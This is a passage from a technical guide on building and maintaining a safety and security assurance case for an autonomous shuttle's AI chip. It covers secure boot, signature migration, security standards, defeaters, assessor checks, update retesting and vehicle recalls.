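2. This program checks the developer's public key against a fingerprint stored in the chip's fuses, then uses the key to check the first piece of firmware.
3. The firmware checks the operating system, which checks the pedestrian program, its weights and its settings.
4. If any check fails, the chip stops and the brakes stay on.

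The team should test the chain by changing one bit in each file in turn and confirming that the shuttle does not move. The test should include the weights and settings, because a chain that ends at the operating system leaves them open to alteration.

A valid signature shows who approved the software, but not whether it is fit for use. The power-saving mode that delayed the shuttle's brakes would have passed every signature check. Old software also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known flaw. Many chips prevent this by storing a minimum version number that can only go up.

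Protection against installing older software can get in the way of a safety fix. After the JetBlue incident, the remedy for many A320s was to return to the previous version of the flight-control software. A shuttle operator that needed to do the same could re-sign the old software under a new version number, but should practise this before an emergency.

### Signatures that may not last

If the shuttle enters service in 2027 and runs for ten years, its signatures must resist forgery until 2037. The mathematics behind them may be broken before then. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, by the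 first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

The statement names no algorithms, so the shuttle's team cannot conclude that its own signatures are weak. The companies also say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, so outsiders cannot judge the details.

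Even within these limits, the announcement is a good reason to avoid a design that depends permanently on one algorithm, including a post-quantum one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production system, but a team that had built HAWK into read-only memory would have had no way to replace it.

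The hardest part to replace is the start-up program in read-only memory. Before ordering, the team should ask which algorithms this program supports and whether the fuses have room for another key. Signature size can also be an obstacle. A signature takes up 64 bytes with ECDSA P-256, a common older scheme, and 2,420 bytes with the smallest version of NIST's ML-DSA standard.

One option is to sign each release with both an older and a post-quantum algorithm and require both signatures to be valid, so that an attacker would have to forge both. If the read-only program supports only the older algorithm, the updater and the later start-up stages can still check both signatures. This protects against false updates over the network, but not against an attacker who can write directly to the start-up storage.

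The team also has to complete any change of signature algorithm before attackers can forge the old signatures. A shuttle accepts the update that introduces the new algorithm because that update is signed with the old one. Once attackers can forge that signature, they can send their own update, and the shuttle cannot distinguish it from the team's. The team should therefore rehearse the change on a test vehicle while the old algorithm is still secure, including the step that makes the shuttle stop accepting the old signatures.

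### Security standards and the safety case

ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to manage cybersecurity risks in road vehicles. Developers list what needs protection, describe the damage that could follow if it were compromised, and trace how an attacker could cause that damage. They rate the damage separately for safety, finance, operation and privacy. The standard's suggested safety scale uses the same severity classes as ISO 26262, so security and safety teams can describe the harm from a failure to detect a pedestrian in the same terms.

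They also rate how feasible each attack is, for instance by the time, expertise and equipment it requires. These ratings can change suddenly. Before GPUThor, for example, a careful engineer could have rated Rowhammer attacks on ECC-protected GPUs as barely feasible.

In aviation, DO-326 (ED-202 in Europe) describes the security process and DO-356 (ED-203) describes the methods. Developers start from the failures in the aircraft's safety assessment and ask which of them an attacker could cause by unauthorised electronic means. This ties security closely to safety, but it leaves gaps for an AI chip. The process does not cover physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming, and it considers theft of a model only if the theft could affect the aircraft's safety. A developer who wants to protect the weights as a trade secret needs a separate argument.

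Most importantly for the shuttle, the other three claims depend on the security claim. The team measured 41 ms with its own software, its own settings and a cap on other programs' memory traffic. An attacker who takes over the passenger displays and removes the cap could bring back the 61 ms the team measured before adding it. The timing argument should therefore include the claim that only signed software can change the cap, and a reference to the test that supports this.

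## Assembling the case, challenging it and keeping it valid

The shuttle's team now has evidence for all four claims, but the pieces of evidence depend on one another. The table shows the whole argument, with two of the claims split into parts. All its contents are invented.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumptions | What would defeat it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SoC gives the same detections as the reference network | Scores differ by at most 0.02; lists match in 10,000 random frames | The frames represent ordinary journeys | A scene in which the SoC keeps losing a pedestrian whom the workstation finds | Supported |
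| Results take at most 50 ms | At most 41 ms in 24 hours with enemy processes | The cap on other programs' memory traffic is on; the enemy processes load every shared part | One result after more than 50 ms | Supported |
| Both still hold at the maker's temperature and voltage limits, under full load | Every chip gives correct outputs for 2,000 images at the limits | Heat and load together cause no extra delay | A late result from a hot, fully loaded chip | **Unsupported** |
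| The shuttle detects hardware errors and brakes; undetected ones are rare enough for ASIL C | Single-point fault metric of 98.3%; residual rate of 8.6 FIT | The external watchdog is present; the maker's rates and coverage are right | A fault on the test bench that goes unnoticed for more than 290 ms | Supported, on the maker's figures |
| Nobody without authorisation can alter the software, weights or settings | The shuttle stayed put after the team changed one bit in any signed file | The signing key is secret; nobody can forge a signature | A way round the start-up checks | Supported |
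| Nobody without authorisation can copy the weights or stored images | Encrypted memory; separate keys for each shuttle | The SoC contains no Trojan | Data hidden in the video link, which could carry all the weights in 67 minutes | **Unsupported** |

Two of the six rows are unsupported, so the top claim is too, however good the other four are. In Assurance 2.0, the method of building assurance cases developed by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, a claim counts as true only if everything beneath it does (*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, 2024). SCSC would call the shuttle's argument "valid but unsupported", because the reasoning fits together but some of the evidence is missing.

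The team can fix the problem in the third row by running the enemy processes for 24 hours in a heated chamber. It can't fix the one in the last row without giving up the video link. Bloomfield and colleagues allow a team to accept a doubt as a residual risk if it justifies in writing why the likelihood and impact are tolerable. The team can do that for the weights, but the stored images may show patients, so the hospital should help decide whether to accept that risk. The team can reduce the harm by deleting images after a day unless there has been an incident. It then has to state the exception in the top claim.

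### Doubts as part of the argument

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. For the timing row, an assessor might raise one of each kind:

- The claim may be false, because the video encoder shares an undocumented buffer with the accelerator.
- The evidence may be unreliable, because the instrument that timed the results had a slow clock.
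- The evidence may be sound without proving the claim, because one day without a late result does not rule out a late result next week.

The timing row counts as unsupported until someone investigates the buffer. If a test shows that the encoder raises the time to 54 ms, the team has to change the shuttle or the claim. If the time stays at 41 ms, the team has refuted the defeater and keeps it in the file as a comment, so that the next assessor with the same worry can find the answer.

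In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. They therefore ask whether a piece of evidence would also fit the opposite claim. The 24-hour run does badly on this test, because about 87% of such runs would contain no late result even if the shuttle produced one a week on average.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets the goal of "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. Nobody can be completely sure of having reached it, so Bloomfield and colleagues also quantify the remaining doubts and add them up. If an assessor is 98% confident in each of the shuttle's six rows, the doubts add up to 12%, which leaves 88% confidence in the top claim. The sum is cautious and works even if several doubts have the same cause.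 Bloomfield and colleagues use it to find the parts of a case that need more work, and leave the verdict to the logical assessment.

A simpler score is the number of defeaters the team has resolved, such as 19 out of 20. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that this method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The one left unresolved might be serious, for example that the brake controller ignores the alarm.

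### Four questions from an assessor

**Was the tested configuration the shipped one?** The assessor compares the shuttle's configuration record with the notes from the timing tests and finds that the record omits the memory cap. The team introduced the cap after writing the record and never updated it. A shuttle could therefore leave the workshop without the cap, pass every start-up check and take 61 ms to process an image.

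The assessor also wants readings from the shuttles themselves. Ford had to recall some 2022 Transit vans a second time because workshops may not have installed the right software in the audio module, which also handles the rear-view picture, even though Ford's records showed successful repairs. If four of the 40 shuttles had a wrong setting, a random check of three would miss all four 72% of the time, and reading all 40 takes little longer.

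**Are the assumptions of use met?** The assessor starts with the external watchdog, without which the shuttle misses an ASIL C target. A parts list shows only that the designers ordered one, so the assessor asks the team to block the SoC's signal to the watchdog on a finished shuttle and watches to see whether the brakes come on.

**Do two claims share a hidden dependency?** The timing and detection rows cite different evidence, but one microcontroller outside the SoC might use the same clock to time the results, act as the watchdog and check the accelerator's speed. If that clock runs 10% slow, a result that took 55 ms appears to have taken 49.5 ms, and an accelerator that has dropped to 1,080 MHz appears to be running at 1,200 MHz. The shuttle would lose its speed check and its protection against late results together, and neither would raise an alarm. The brake controller could guard against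 this by comparing the microcontroller's clock with its own.

A team that has a certificate still needs an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measurement from the useful claim that the team draws from it, and expect the team to justify the step between them. To get from a certificate to "this chip reports pedestrians in time", the team needs evidence from the shuttle itself. A good service record is not enough by itself either. Lesage and colleagues explain that in aviation, a developer can take credit for earlier service only if the new function, use and environment do not invalidate the original assurance.

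### The case for prescriptive standards

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire. The regulator sets goals, and the developer, who knows the system best, shows how the system meets them. Some engineers would prefer a fixed list of required steps to an argument that each developer constructs. Habli and colleagues support the goal-based approach but acknowledge that it lacks robust evidence of effectiveness and that industries adopt it because it seems sensible. Safety cases can also degenerate into paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

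Some of the best evidence for fixed lists comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour assurance cases. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure in verification, the step that checks a system against its specification. Verification is mostly done by code reviews, static analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive but familiar to the industry. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the accidents to inadequate requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor. Checking that a chip does what it should is verification, so this record is a point in favour of fixed lists for hardware.

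The record doesn't fully apply to AI chips, because aircraft developers could read the code they were checking, while the shuttle's team cannot see inside its SoC. Standards also arrive late, and ED-324 has been delayed repeatedly. It is sensible to treat the standards' lists as a minimum and use the argument to cover whatever they leave out. A team that only followed a list could easily miss the slow clock, because each of the three checks would pass on its own.

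### When one claim gets in the way of another

Freezing the configuration keeps the test results valid but leaves security flaws unfixed. Fixing a flaw can invalidate the timing results. Ashmore and Sharp give the example of microcode updates that change speculative execution, in which a processor core starts work before it is clear whether the work is needed. Fast retests reduce this conflict. The full image comparison takes 14 hours, and the timing runs at normal and high temperature take 24 hours each, so the team can finish everything in a day with three test boards. If attackers are already using the flaw, the operator can park the shuttles for that day.

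Ashmore and Sharp judge how much logging could delay results by asking whether the log depends on the chip's own features and whether the resources it needs vary with the situation. A log that grows with the number of pedestrians takes longest to write on a busy street. The team can avoid this by always writing a record with room for all 200 permitted objects. At 32 bytes per object, that is 6.4 KB per image, or 128 KB a second. The microcontroller outside the SoC can record when each result arrives, which adds no work to the SoC.

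Locked debug ports make faults harder to diagnose. A chip could erase its memory before a port opens, which solves the security problem but might destroy the flipped bit the maker is looking for. The shuttle should therefore copy its error counters and a fingerprint of the weights in memory to the log as soon as it stops. If that isn't enough, the team can remove the keys' access to the rest of the fleet and let the maker unlock that one chip.

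An extra channel can also do harm. For a system with two redundant parts, A and B, Bloomfield and colleagues require separate claims that the system is safe with A alone, with B alone, and with both working, because the two might interfere with each other. A second network on the shuttle's SoC would compete for memory and could break the 50 ms limit. A second network on a separate chip would not affect the timing but could still cause needless stops. If each channel caused one every 200 hours, the fleet would make 1,200 needless stops in its 120,000 hours a year instead of 600.

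### What to retest after a change

One engineer should read the maker's errata every month and record a decision on each new entry, including those that don't affect the shuttle. The reason matters because it can stop being true. The team dismissed the invented memory-controller defect because the shuttle never lets its processor cores sleep. If a later release let them sleep to save battery power, the defect would matter, even though the maker had published nothing new. The team should therefore link each decision to the settings it depends on.

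For planned changes, the team can decide in advance what to repeat:

| Change | Repeat in full | A short check is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Reading back all settings; timing; alarms and safety island; start-up and isolation tests | Detections, using the 2,000 stored images |
| Compiler | Comparison of workstation and SoC; timing; fault injection | Signature of the new file |
| Model | Accuracy of the network itself; comparison of workstation and SoC; timing; fault injection | Signature of the new file |
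| Chip revision | Everything, with the new errata, safety manual and certificate | Nothing |

The team can sometimes do less than the table requires. For example, if a new compiler produces a file with the same fingerprint as the old file, nothing in the vehicle has changed.

### One update, from patch to road

Suppose the maker releases firmware 4.2.2, which closes a flaw that lets any program change protected settings. The flaw defeats the shuttle's claim about alteration. It also weakens the timing claim, since an attacker could remove the memory cap. The team works through the update as follows, with invented results:

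1. It marks all six rows of the argument as open for the new version and switches off the passenger displays in the fleet, the likeliest way in.
2. It reads the settings back from a test board and finds that the new firmware has turned the memory cap off, which is the default. Thanks to the assessor, the record now has a line for the cap, so a start-up check would have caught this too. The team turns the cap back on.
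3. It repeats the timing runs. The longest time is 43 ms at normal temperature and 47 ms in the heated chamber, so the smallest margin is now 3 ms.
4. It runs the 2,000 stored images and gets exactly the same outputs as before, so the earlier comparison with the workstation still stands.
5. It gives the display program the highest privileges and confirms that the program can no longer change the cap. It repeats the alarm and start-up tests.
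6. It installs the update on two shuttles for a week, then on the other 38.

The team also has to check which chips the fleet contains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, describes an update that caused a fault on only one version of the hardware. On 10 April 2026, Tesla learned that release 2026.8.6 delayed the rear-view picture on an engineering vehicle, and stopped distributing it that day. A corrected version followed on 11 April. The recall still covered 218,868 cars, in which the picture could stay blank for up to 11 seconds after start-up.

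All of them had Hardware 3, which S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla recalls nearly 219,000 vehicles in US to fix glitch* identifies as a Full Self-Driving computer. Tesla had stopped building cars with it in January 2024. If some of the shuttles have an older revision of the SoC, one of the two trial shuttles should have it too.

### Reconstructing an incident

After a near miss, the team has to find out whether the chip or the network was at fault. To do this, it needs a log of the capture and arrival times of each result, the list of pedestrians, the software and settings, the temperatures, voltages and clock speeds, the error counters, and the pictures. Thirty seconds of pictures at the network's input size take up about 440 MB, which the shuttle can overwrite continuously and save when it brakes hard.

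The team can then run the same pictures on the workstation. If the workstation also misses the pedestrian, the network is probably at fault. If it finds the pedestrian, the team repeats the run on the shuttle's own SoC. Another miss suggests a lasting defect or a difference in the arithmetic, while a correct answer points to a brief fault or a damaged weight that a restart has since reloaded. The team can tell these last two apart using the fingerprint taken before the restart. The pictures were recorded after the image signal processor, so the team also needs raw camera data to check that processor.

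### Comparing failures with the prediction

At 500 FIT, the fleet's 40 SoCs should have a total of 0.06 random faults a year, or about one every 17 years. If the team confirms two in the first year, the prediction is probably wrong, because the chance of two or more at that rate is below 0.2%. A year without faults gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 25,000 FIT, 50 times the prediction, and the count leaves out errors nobody noticed. The team should ask the maker for failure figures from other customers.

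It should also investigate clusters of small problems before there are enough of them to analyse statistically. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* mentions an increase in warranty claims for a Ford module that processes camera images. WardsAuto reports that the module may fail more often when it tracks many moving objects at once. According to Ford (2026), the interruptions last less than a second, but repeated ones could lead to a prolonged loss of driver assistance, including the system that helps avoid collisions. On the shuttle, a module that fails in crowds would defeat the claim about working under full load.

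### A recall of Tesla's car computers

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025) describes Tesla's recall of 239,382 cars because their computers could short-circuit when the car powered up. Tesla traced the problem to certain software releases. Combined with particular hardware and cold weather, these could increase a reverse current that damaged the primary or secondary power component, or both. Tesla estimated that 2% of the cars had the defect. By the end of December 2024, it had identified 887 warranty claims and 68 field reports, and knew of no collisions or injuries.

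The legal ground for the recall was the loss of the rear-view camera. The filing refers only to a "car computer", which Electrek identifies as the Full Self-Driving computer. Electrek also reports that active safety features stop working when this computer fails. It found cases from as early as July 2024, but Tesla dates the rise in replacements from 21 November.

On the shuttle, such a failure would defeat the claim about unlikely situations, because the computer fails under a combination of conditions that the maker's limits may well allow. Testing the cold, the software and the hardware separately could miss it. The detection claim might still hold, since a shuttle whose SoC fails at start-up does not move. But if the secondary power component were meant to back up the first, one cause could disable both, and the team would have to withdraw any claim that they fail independently. The failure-rate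 calculation would not reveal the fault, because it is systematic.

A small test programme would probably not have found the defect either. If 2% of chips fail this way, a cold-start test of three boards has a 6% chance of including an affected chip, and a test of all 40 shuttles has a 55% chance.

Tesla issued an update that changes the power-up sequence, but software cannot repair a burnt component. In a letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall* (2025), Tesla also offered to replace computers that had been stressed before the update and might fail later. The shuttle's team would also have to replace such computers. A shuttle with the right software and settings could still have a damaged chip, so the team would need the log of its cold starts before the update to decide whether the old test results still apply to it.
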